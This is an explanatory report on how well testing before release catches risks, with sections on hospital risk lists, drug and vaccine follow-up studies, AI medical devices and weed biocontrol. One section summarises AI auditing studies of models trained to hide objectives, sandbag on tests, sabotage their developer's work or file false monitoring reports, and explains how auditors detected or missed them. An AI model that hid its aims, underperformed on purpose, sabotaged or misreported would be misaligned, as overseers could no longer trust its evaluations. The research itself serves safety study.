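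Even a failure on the list can be ranked too low. The usual method multiplies the scores for severity, probability and detectability. If two failures both score 8 for detectability, one with severity 3 and probability 8 gets 192 points, and so does one with severity 8 and probability 3. A frequent nuisance and a less frequent serious injury therefore get the same priority. Raising each severity score by one point adds 64 points to the nuisance but only 24 to the injury. Shebl and colleagues consider the multiplication invalid because the scores show only the order of the failures, not how far apart they are.

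A UK centre that treats lung cancer with radiotherapy had a similar rate of misses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that 13 of 38 incidents were not on the centre's list. The list therefore covered 66%, which the paper describes as comparable to an earlier study by Yang and colleagues. Including the antibiotic incidents, 38 of 60 were anticipated, or 63%.

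This figure counts incidents, not kinds of failure. The antibiotic teams' nine missed incidents came from only two gaps in their lists. A list can cover most kinds of failure and still miss the most common one. The samples are also small, and both come from processes that hospitals had been running for years. A team listing the hazards of a new product has no incident reports and less experience to draw on, so it may well miss more.

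Hospitals can update their lists of possible failures as incidents come in. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a project in which a safety officer checked staff reports of new problems against the existing list and linked a report to an existing entry if one covered the problem. This is a sensible way to fill gaps when the reports are mostly near misses, but it works only after something has gone wrong.

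### Auditing an AI model with a concealed aim

AI researchers have built a more direct test called the auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams investigate it without knowing what the flaw is.

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train a model with an automated system that scores its answers, and such systems have biases. Marks and colleagues gave their model the aim of exploiting these biases and trained it not to reveal that aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the auditors' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data. Several teams identified both the aim and the particular biases. Success depended heavily on having samples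 of the training data, and the team without them failed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams uncovered the secret of a model trained to conceal it, which is a good result. But because only one team failed, the game alone can't show whether the cause was a lack of data or skill, or bad luck. People who know the secret can't play again, and there are too few expert auditors to run the game with hundreds of new teams.

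AI auditors can play the game repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, reports that an automated auditor solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to winning, which supports the view that the unsuccessful human team was held back by its lack of access. These rates may be somewhat inflated, since Anthropic used the game to develop the auditor as well as to test it.

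Anthropic also built an auditor that designs a test for a behaviour the researchers specify. In 88% of runs, it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another auditor, which had to look for worrying behaviour of any kind, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing a large number of suspicious conversations for a human to read. The auditor that knew its target scored higher, as one would expect, but the tasks are too different for the gap between 88% and 70% to measure the value of knowing the target.

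*AuditBench* has a much larger collection of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

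The effect of access was less simple here than in the earlier game. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with some models, but never as much as the best ways of varying the prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable auditor might do better.

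Extra information could even hinder the auditor. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads. In another case, the auditor had summaries that directly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but it mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but finding the right hypothesis among so many is hard. This is also why a known hazard is easier to test for than an unforeseen risk.

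Using more than one testing method helped the auditor find undisclosed flaws. In ordinary conversation, the auditor discovered a model's concealed concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When the auditor also had reports from a separate automated testing tool, it found the concern for animals in only 37 runs but the habit of agreeing in 41. Because the second approach was slightly worse overall, someone choosing a single method by average score would have rejected it, even though it was much better at finding a flaw that the first usually missed.

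### Exercises that included harmless models

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted flaw, and the auditor was not penalized for nine wrong guesses. The benchmark's success rates therefore don't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a harmless model. The UK government's AI Security Institute designed an exercise that could measure this.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless. The team also gave models odd habits to confuse the investigators, a second team of three or four people who had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging.

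The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This helped them find the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

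Taylor and colleagues found that a very small amount of further training on the test task brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer could train every model this way before measuring its abilities, without working out which ones needed it. Taylor and colleagues recommend doing this for now, though they warn that models which sandbag for other reasons may be harder to deal with.

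An exercise at Anthropic in January 2026 came out very differently. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor put the models through about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

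The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but its overall summaries and average scores did not reflect it for the other two models. All five models behaved erratically in many conversations, so the averages hid the incriminating ones. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations instead of relying on averages, which was part of the human contribution.

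The Institute's investigators faced opponents who were trying to fool them, while Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which Treutlein and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The two exercises are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that auditors can catch open misbehaviour but struggle with models designed to mislead them. Neither exercise establishes how well auditors would catch an accidental flaw in a real model.

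Both exercises were also very small. If auditors catch a proportion d of saboteurs, they will catch three out of three with probability d³. This falls to 5% when d is about 0.37, so a perfect score on three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. Similarly, clearing both harmless models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from their single team of investigators.

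The way auditors question a model can also create false alarms. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read models' answers and had to describe any hidden trait or conclude that there was none. When a model's instructions forbade it to deny having goals, the auditor rarely cleared models that had no hidden trait. The main false lead was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models. The auditor was also imprecise about real traits. With one model, it typically noticed the support for animal welfare but missed the part a user would want to know about, which was that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals.

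False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. In these exercises, 40% or 60% of the models had a planted flaw. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 models had one, and that auditors caught 60% of these but also flagged 20% of the harmless models. They would correctly flag 30 models and wrongly flag 190, so about six warnings in seven would be false. They would clear 780 models, of which 20 would be flawed. A clean audit would therefore reduce the chance that a model was flawed from 5% to about 2.6%, which is useful but far from enough to show that the model is safe.

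### From planted flaws to unforeseen ones

In all these AI exercises, the auditors knew there was a flaw to find. The Institute's investigators and Bowman also knew what kind of flaw it was. A tester with a deadline and an apparently normal product has much less reason to keep looking after the first few checks find nothing. The hospital teams were closer to that situation, since they were told only to list what might go wrong, and they missed the failure that their colleagues reported most often. But they were working from experience in meetings, and an auditor who can put thousands of questions to a model is more likely to find a flaw by accident.

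Detection rates for planted flaws probably overstate how well the same testers would find risks that nobody had imagined, because somebody had already thought of the planted flaws. Those in *AuditBench* include flattery, secret loyalties and invented citations, which AI researchers have discussed for years. An auditor familiar with that research could guess several of them without questioning the model. That knowledge would not have helped with the imaginary soil bacterium that disorientated bees.

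However, planted flaws could be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents built the sandbagging into the models directly, as a malicious developer might, and that a flaw arising by accident in training may be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the flaws planted in their own models are easier to find than natural ones, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clear traces inside it. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

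Auditors searching broadly have found some behaviours that nobody planted. While testing Claude Opus 4 before its release, Anthropic's automated auditor found that the model tended to drift into spiritual themes, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This was more a curiosity than a danger. Anthropic has no detection rate for discoveries like this.

These experiments can count the discovery of an unplanted flaw as a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their models had before training, so an auditor could report a real problem and get no credit because it was not the planted one. In the sabotage exercise, one of the supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false report while monitoring other AI activity. Bowman treated this as a reason for suspicion. If he had classified the model as a saboteur, the exercise would have counted a false alarm,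 even though the false report would have been worth investigating in a real audit before release.

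## Follow-up studies of approved medicines, vaccines and medical devices

Approved medicines provide good evidence about dangers that nobody planted as a test. Regulators list every drug they approve, so researchers can track all the drugs approved in a given period over the following years and count how many turned out to have serious problems. The drugs that testing kept off the market also matter in judging how well it works, but there is much less information about them.

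### What human trials stop

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications on how often drugs fail in human trials. It found an average failure rate of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% from 2000 to 2017.

Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to "biological" reasons, but that category includes lack of benefit and problems with how the body absorbs or processes a drug. Safety alone accounts for much less. Among late-stage failures for which companies gave a reason, the reason was safety in 28% of cases in 2011–2012 and 24% in 2013–2015, according to analyses cited in *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*. These percentages include drugs whose effective dose was too close to the harmful one. Hwang and colleagues put the share at 17%, according to *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova,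 Fox and colleagues, 2026). The share also varies by company. AstraZeneca, for example, ended more than half of its discontinued projects because of safety problems.

*What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* points out that companies may see an early failure as a win if it reveals an intractable risk before the expensive phase 3 trials. But once a company abandons a drug, nobody learns whether the warning was a false alarm. Even if the warning was correct, patients might have accepted the harm in return for the drug's benefit.

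A regulator can keep a dangerous drug off the market without identifying the danger, as happened in the most famous success of US drug review. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Nobody had yet connected thalidomide with missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Doctors in Germany and Australia made the connection in late 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following March. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with these defects, but only about 17 in the United States.

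Kelsey's insistence on better data delayed approval long enough for the harm to become visible elsewhere. Such a delay can protect people from a hazard that reviewers didn't foresee, but only if others use the product first. It also holds back drugs that turn out to be safe.

### How well animal tests predict harm in people

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) used data from 12 companies on 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxic effects in people, and examined whether animals had shown the same effects. Animals had shown 71% of these effects. Non-rodents, such as dogs and monkeys, had shown 63%, and rodents had shown 43%.

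Olson and colleagues looked only at toxic effects that had occurred in people, so their 71% is the share of those effects that animal tests detected. Their data can't be used to measure how often animal tests give false alarms. A later study by the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, measured both detection and false alarms. Filipova and colleagues report that animal tests in that study detected 48% of the toxic effects that later appeared in people, and that 43% of the warnings from animals proved correct. When animals showed no toxic effect, people also showed none in 86% of cases.

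The Consortium's figures together imply that about 20% of its comparisons involved a toxic effect in people. Finding no toxic effect in animals therefore raised the chance of there being none in people only from about 80% to 86%. Finding a toxic effect in animals was more informative, since it roughly doubled the chance of one in people, from 20% to 43%. In some cases where only animals were harmed, the test may have prevented harm to people, because doctors choose the first human doses partly to stay below those that harmed animals.

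Critics of animal testing often cite a much lower figure. Van Meer and colleagues (2012), in *The ability of animal studies to detect serious post marketing adverse events is limited*, found that animal studies had identified only 19% of serious reactions discovered after approval. But this figure can't show the overall detection rate, because it covers only reactions that earlier tests missed or that didn't stop the drug from being approved. It is more troubling that about a fifth of these reactions had been visible in animals.

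All of these studies lack data on drugs that companies dropped after animal tests. If those drugs would have harmed people, animal tests are better than the figures suggest, but if they would have been safe, the tests produce more false alarms. Filipova and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives, acknowledge that how these drugs would have affected people is unknown. Animal tests can fail badly, as they did for TGN1412, an antibody that made six volunteers critically ill in 2006.

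### How many approved drugs turn out to have serious problems

Researchers following approved drugs often look for new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, which appear in a prominent box in a drug's official prescribing information. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual volumes of a drug reference book for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared, and also counted drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Lasser's team later extended the period to 2009 in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014). *How safe are new drugs?* counted withdrawals in Canada.

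Other researchers also counted less drastic action. Downing and colleagues included public FDA alerts called safety communications, according to Brennan's summary of their study, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017). Two other teams also counted ordinary changes to a drug's safety information. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered drugs for rare diseases, and *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covered cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early signs of benefit, before companies had shown, for example, that patients lived longer.

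| Study | Drugs | What counts as a problem | Drugs with a problem | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, US, 1975–1999 | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| *Era of faster FDA drug approval* | 748, US, 1975–2009 | Boxed warning | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| *How safe are new drugs?* | 528, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal for safety | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Downing and colleagues, in Brennan | 222, US, 2001–2010 | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 32% | 1.4% |
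| Fan and colleagues | 214 for rare diseases, US, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related change to the label | 69.2% | 0% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 for cancer, US, 2011–2020 | Any new warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 69.2% | 3.8% |

The raw percentages understate how many drugs will eventually have a problem, because problems with the newest drugs have had little time to emerge. Lasser and colleagues adjusted for this with a standard statistical method that uses data on each drug only for as long as researchers could follow it. They estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, about twice the raw figure of 10.2%. The estimated chance of withdrawal alone was 4%.

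These studies allow a rough comparison between the drugs that trials stop for safety reasons and those withdrawn later. If 100 drugs enter human trials, about 91 fail. If safety accounts for 17% to 28% of those failures, trials stop about 15 to 25 drugs for safety reasons. Of the nine that reach the market, about 4% are later withdrawn for safety reasons, which amounts to about a third of one drug. On these figures, trials stop at least 40 drugs for safety reasons for every one later withdrawn for them.

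That comparison is crude, since the safety percentages come from late-stage failures and withdrawal is a narrow measure of harm. It also counts every drug that trials stopped as a real danger. Still, it seems clear that testing before release stops far more drugs than regulators or companies later withdraw.

Problems that testing misses often take years to emerge. Downing and colleagues found a median of 4.2 years between approval and a drug's first safety event, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Most of the main trials that support FDA approval follow fewer than 1,000 patients for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Half of the withdrawals that Lasser and colleagues counted came within two years, but half of all the changes they tracked took more than seven.

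### Learning more about a drug and regretting its release

Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues followed after FDA approval, 36 (nearly 70%) had some later safety action, and 33 had new entries under "warnings and precautions". Only two left the market for safety reasons, so the later actions do not mean that the FDA should have kept all 36 off the market. For the other 34, the FDA and the companies learned more about the risks and told doctors, who could watch for the harm or choose another drug for vulnerable patients.

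Much of the difference between the studies comes from how they define a safety event. Fricker reports that Downing and colleagues found safety events in 21.4% of cancer and blood-disease drugs, compared with 60% of psychiatric drugs. Mooghali and colleagues' figure was 69.2%, but they counted more kinds of event. Of the kinds that Downing's team counted, Mooghali's team recorded new boxed warnings for six drugs, safety communications for four and withdrawals for two. That is at most 12 of 52 drugs, or 23%. The two studies cover different periods, but they seem to have found similar rates of serious events.

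Very broad definitions of a safety concern can make the record of testing before approval look disastrous. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries. They report that only seven treatments met their definition of success, and that six of these (86%) later raised major safety concerns. They counted any new contraindication, meaning a new kind of patient who shouldn't take the drug, as a major concern. They describe this part of their work as exploratory.

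Many severe warnings also concern drugs that experts already thought were dangerous. Fan and colleagues found that 31 of their 214 drugs had a severe safety event after approval, defined as a new or strengthened boxed warning, a suspension or a withdrawal. Only eight of the 31 received their first boxed warning, while the FDA strengthened an existing one for the other 23. The only suspended drug, the leukaemia treatment ponatinib, came off the market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later for a narrower group of patients.

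### Which dangers the trials missed

Most of the dangers that emerged later were familiar kinds of harm. Of the 81 changes that Lasser and colleagues counted, 54 concerned the liver, blood, heart and circulation, or pregnancy. Testers had usually missed that a particular drug caused the harm, how often it did so, or which patients were at risk.

A familiar harm can have an unforeseen cause, such as an interaction between two drugs. Four of the 16 withdrawn drugs left the market because of dangerous interactions with other medicines, according to Lasser and colleagues. One was terfenadine, an allergy drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm in people who also took certain other drugs, including the antifungal ketoconazole. It stayed on sale for almost 13 years. Testers knew that drugs could interact, but 1,000 drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, so nobody could test every pair in people.

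Doctors can also prescribe a drug to patients who are very different from those in its trials. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time heartburn in adults, but many paediatricians gave it to babies with reflux. Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of these babies died, though such reports do not show that the drug caused every death. Better trials in adults would not have revealed how babies would react.

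In other cases, testers saw the hazard but the FDA still approved the drug. Alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, had caused ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow) in trials. The company withdrew it because of this nine months after approval, though the FDA let it return in 2002 with restrictions. In trials, the antibiotic grepafloxacin had produced signs of a heart-rhythm problem and may have caused two deaths. In a statement accompanying the study, Sidney Wolfe, who worked on it with Lasser, added the muscle relaxant rapacuronium, which had caused breathing problems in trials and was linked to five deaths after approval.

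These cases can't show how often overruling happens, because Wolfe and his colleagues picked them as examples. A fair count would also include drugs whose warning signs in trials weren't followed by harm. The FDA thought the study overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). One response, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Doctors Should Prescribe Tried-and-True Over New Drugs*, was that use after approval also reveals unexpected benefits, as it did for cholesterol-lowering drugs.

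### Rotavirus vaccines and the size of a trial

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children and, in the 1990s, killed several hundred thousand of them a year, mostly in poor countries. The first US vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated babies.

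Experts had suspected this danger before approval. In the trials, intussusception had occurred in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies and 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Because the vaccinated group was more than twice as large, at least five of the six cases would fall in that group about 39% of the time even if the vaccine had no effect. The FDA therefore approved the vaccine, the label mentioned the cases, and health officials watched for more.

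A risk of 1 in 10,000 should cause about one extra case of intussusception in a trial that vaccinates 10,000 babies. Unvaccinated babies can develop intussusception too, so one extra case is hard to distinguish from chance, and the rule of three overstates how well the trial can detect the risk.

The makers of the next two vaccines therefore ran much larger trials. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari et al., 2006) reports a RotaTeq trial of about 68,000 babies, with six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. Unlike the RotaShield cases, these did not cluster soon after vaccination. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios et al., 2006) reports a Rotarix trial of about 63,000 babies, with six cases in the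 vaccine group and seven in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

Both vaccines later turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception, which the CDC puts at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 vaccinated babies. About 34,000 babies in the larger trial received the vaccine, so it would have caused between 0.3 and 1.7 extra cases on average. That is too few to detect reliably, even in a trial of 68,000 babies. The trial did provide good evidence against a much larger risk, which was the concern after RotaShield.

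Health authorities kept recommending the newer rotavirus vaccines because they prevent far more serious illness than they cause. RotaShield might have done the same in countries where rotavirus killed many children, but its withdrawal in the United States made it hard to use anywhere else, and its main successors became available only in the mid-2000s. The monitoring system found a real danger quickly, but the withdrawal that followed may have led to deaths that the vaccine would have prevented.

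### Gene and cell therapies and harm that comes late

A bigger trial can reveal rare harms, but not those that take longer to develop than the trial lasts. This is a particular problem for gene therapies, since a single treatment can change a patient's cells permanently.

Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London began treating boys with SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves babies almost without an immune system. They used a modified virus to insert a working gene into the boys' blood-forming cells. Most of the 20 boys gained a working immune system, but five developed leukaemia two to six years later, and one of them died. The virus had inserted its genetic material near genes that can cause cancer. Researchers had known this was possible but thought it very unlikely, and the first two years without a case seemed to support them.

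Later gene therapies used viruses designed to reduce this risk, but they did not eliminate it. When the FDA approved Skysona in 2022 for a fatal childhood brain disease, three of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancer, and its label carried a boxed warning. By August 2025 the number had risen to ten of 67, or 15%. The FDA then restricted the treatment to boys without a suitable matched donor for a stem-cell transplant. The testers had identified the cancer risk and seen cases before approval, but the number of cases more than tripled with a few more years of follow-up.

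One concern about CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment, was that it could cause new cancers. Doctors take a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, add a gene that helps them attack the cancer, and return them to the body. In *Secondary Cancers after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, Verdun and Marks (2024), who were then at the FDA, reported 22 cases of T-cell cancer after more than 27,000 US treatments, or about 8 per 10,000. At that rate, a trial of 100 patients would have about an 8% chance of including at least one case.

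The FDA listed new cancers as a possible risk of CAR-T therapy from the start and told manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years. In January 2024 it called for boxed warnings, but judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks. It is difficult to prove that the therapy caused a patient's cancer, because most patients have also had chemotherapy, which can cause cancer too. But in three cases investigators found the inserted gene in the cancer cells. The FDA has loosened other rules as it has gained experience. In June 2025 it dropped a special safety programme for hospitals giving CAR-T. The programme had mainly concerned side effects that appear soon after treatment.

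Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, harmed patients much sooner. The FDA first approved it in 2023 for boys aged four and five who could walk, then extended the approval in 2024 to older patients, including some who could not. In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. In July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but then agreed, and later that month it resumed shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA added a boxed warning and limited the treatment to patients who could walk.

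Liver injury was a known hazard of Elevidys and had been on its label from the beginning. But most of the evidence came from younger, lighter boys, and the dose rises with body weight. Their safety record was not enough to show that the treatment was safe for other patients with the same disease.

### Medical devices that use AI

Many medical devices reach the market with much less clinical testing than drugs. In the United States, a company can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without running a trial in patients. Companies have used this route for most devices that use AI, such as software that checks scans for signs of disease.

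*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, followed 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (tests of their performance with patients or patient data).

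This is consistent with the idea that more testing before release would catch more flaws, especially those that show up in the first year. But the study can't establish this, because companies did not choose at random which devices to validate. Devices with and without validation may differ in complexity and in how many hospitals use them. A recall can mean anything from a software update to removal from the market, so the 6.3% is not directly comparable with the 3% or 4% of drugs withdrawn for safety. Many of the devices were also new, so more may be recalled later.

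### What follow-up studies leave out

Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of harmful drug reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system, so follow-up studies may miss a lot of harm. Rare and striking injuries, such as liver failure in a healthy young person, are the easiest to link to a drug. A small increase in heart attacks among elderly patients is much harder to notice, though it could kill more people.

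Mooghali and colleagues' results suggest that closer study after approval uncovers more risks. For 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, the follow-up studies required for accelerated approval included safety analyses, and 12 of those 13 (92%) had a later safety action, compared with 62% of the other 39. But regulators may have asked for safety analyses because they already suspected a problem, so closer study may not explain the whole difference.

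Much of the research after approval isn't designed to find new risks in the patients who first received the drug. Skydel and colleagues identified 600 company trials of 37 medicines that the FDA had approved without requiring new clinical studies. Only 12% of the trials exclusively studied the use that the FDA had first approved, and the median trial had 44 participants. Companies also voluntarily commit to follow-up work, but Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) found in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* that only 33 of 331 such commitments were for new clinical trials. The FDA had to publish the status of 27 of these trials, but its databases had no up-to-date or final status for 12 of them.

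Follow-up studies can also find very little. South Korea long required companies to monitor new drugs in ordinary medical practice, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 of these studies. Where investigators measured effectiveness, they never judged it significantly different from that in the earlier trials. One study of an anti-inflammatory drug recorded suspected reactions missing from the label in 3.1% of patients, but its investigators concluded that there was no significant new safety information. Their judgement may be fair, but the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't have revealed a modest increase in a common illness.

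The date of a warning also doesn't reliably show when somebody discovered the danger. Lasser and colleagues found that three beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, received the same boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983, 1985 and 1987, while three others still had no such warning. Among drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn somewhere in the world, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Regulators may need some of the time between the report and the withdrawal to confirm that the drug is responsible, but patients keep taking it while they do.

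Withdrawals have different weaknesses as a measure. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that they are rare and can depend on factors other than safety. A company may withdraw a drug because it sells poorly, and a regulator may leave a dangerous one on the market because patients have no alternative. Even a correct warning may not prevent harm, because doctors often do not follow boxed warnings, according to *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*.

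## Field records of organisms released after expert review

A released organism can keep spreading and evolving, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous drug stops once regulators take it off the market. Reviewers of organisms therefore have to predict what the descendants will do, including in places where nobody meant them to go.

The longest record of such releases comes from biological weed control. A foreign plant often becomes a weed because it arrived without the insects and diseases that attack it in its native range. Researchers collect some of these natural enemies, mostly insects, and release them as "agents" against the weed. A successful agent sustains its own population at almost no cost. Specialists have catalogued the world's known releases since the nineteenth century, so researchers can follow these agents much as Lasser and colleagues followed drugs.

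### How testers predict what an insect will eat

The main worry is that an agent will also eat crops, garden plants or native wild plants. Testers can't try every plant, so they start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards to more distant ones. Related plants tend to share the traits a specialised insect uses to recognise its food.

In a no-choice test, testers shut the insects in with a single plant species and see whether they feed, lay eggs and produce healthy young. In a choice test, the insects can also reach the target weed. Stutz, De Clerck-Floate and colleagues (2021) tested a moth that might control oxeye daisy in *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana*. In no-choice tests, it could develop on 11 of the 74 species tested. But a caged insect may accept plants that it would ignore in the wild, so testers also survey what it eats in its native range.

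Until about 1960, testers of weed biocontrol agents either did no tests on other plants or mainly checked that the agent would spare crops. Over the next three decades, they tested more relatives of the weed, but usually ones from the weed's native range. From about 1990, they increasingly included native plants from the region where the agent would be released.

### What the agents ate after release

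Two reviews have compared these releases with later reports of attacks on other plants. The first was Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* The other was Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*

| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 512, up to 2012 | 457, up to 2008 |
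| Agents with a recorded attack on other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Agents that harm or could harm whole plant populations | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), or 3 with the cactus moth |

Hinz and colleagues also used theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers, which may be why they found more attacks. Both reviews count agents that died out after release and so had little chance to harm anything. Suckling and Sforza report that about 36% of weed agents failed to establish in New Zealand. If the same share failed everywhere, about 1.2% of the surviving agents in their review would have harmed plant populations, which is still a low rate.

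Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases to see how well testers had predicted them. They judged that 70 (53%) were predicted, or at least predictable from what was known before release. Of the other 62 cases, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested. In the remaining four, an agent attacked a plant that testers had tested and judged safe.

Hinz and colleagues express those four mistakes as less than 1% of all releases. This makes the tests look better than they should, because most releases led to no recorded attack that a tester could have missed. It is fairer to compare the mistakes with the number of attacks on plants that testers had tried. Under the review's definitions, only attacks on tested plants could count as predictable, so the detection rate for tested plants was 70 out of 74, or about 95%. The rate for all attacked plants was 53%, because testers had often left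 out plants that were later attacked.

Even 53% somewhat overstates the detection rate, because in 21 of the 70 cases the attack was worse than testers had expected. Nineteen of these cases involved three weevils that eat North American thistles. Counting all 21 as misses would lower the rate to 37%.

Longer and better lists of test plants seem to have helped. Untested plants were involved in 54% of the cases from releases between 1961 and 1990, but only 16% of those from releases between 1991 and 2008. The share of releases followed by any attack fell from 14.8% in the period up to 1960 to 5.3% in the most recent period. Stricter import rules may explain part of the fall, and the newest agents have had less time to cause harm.

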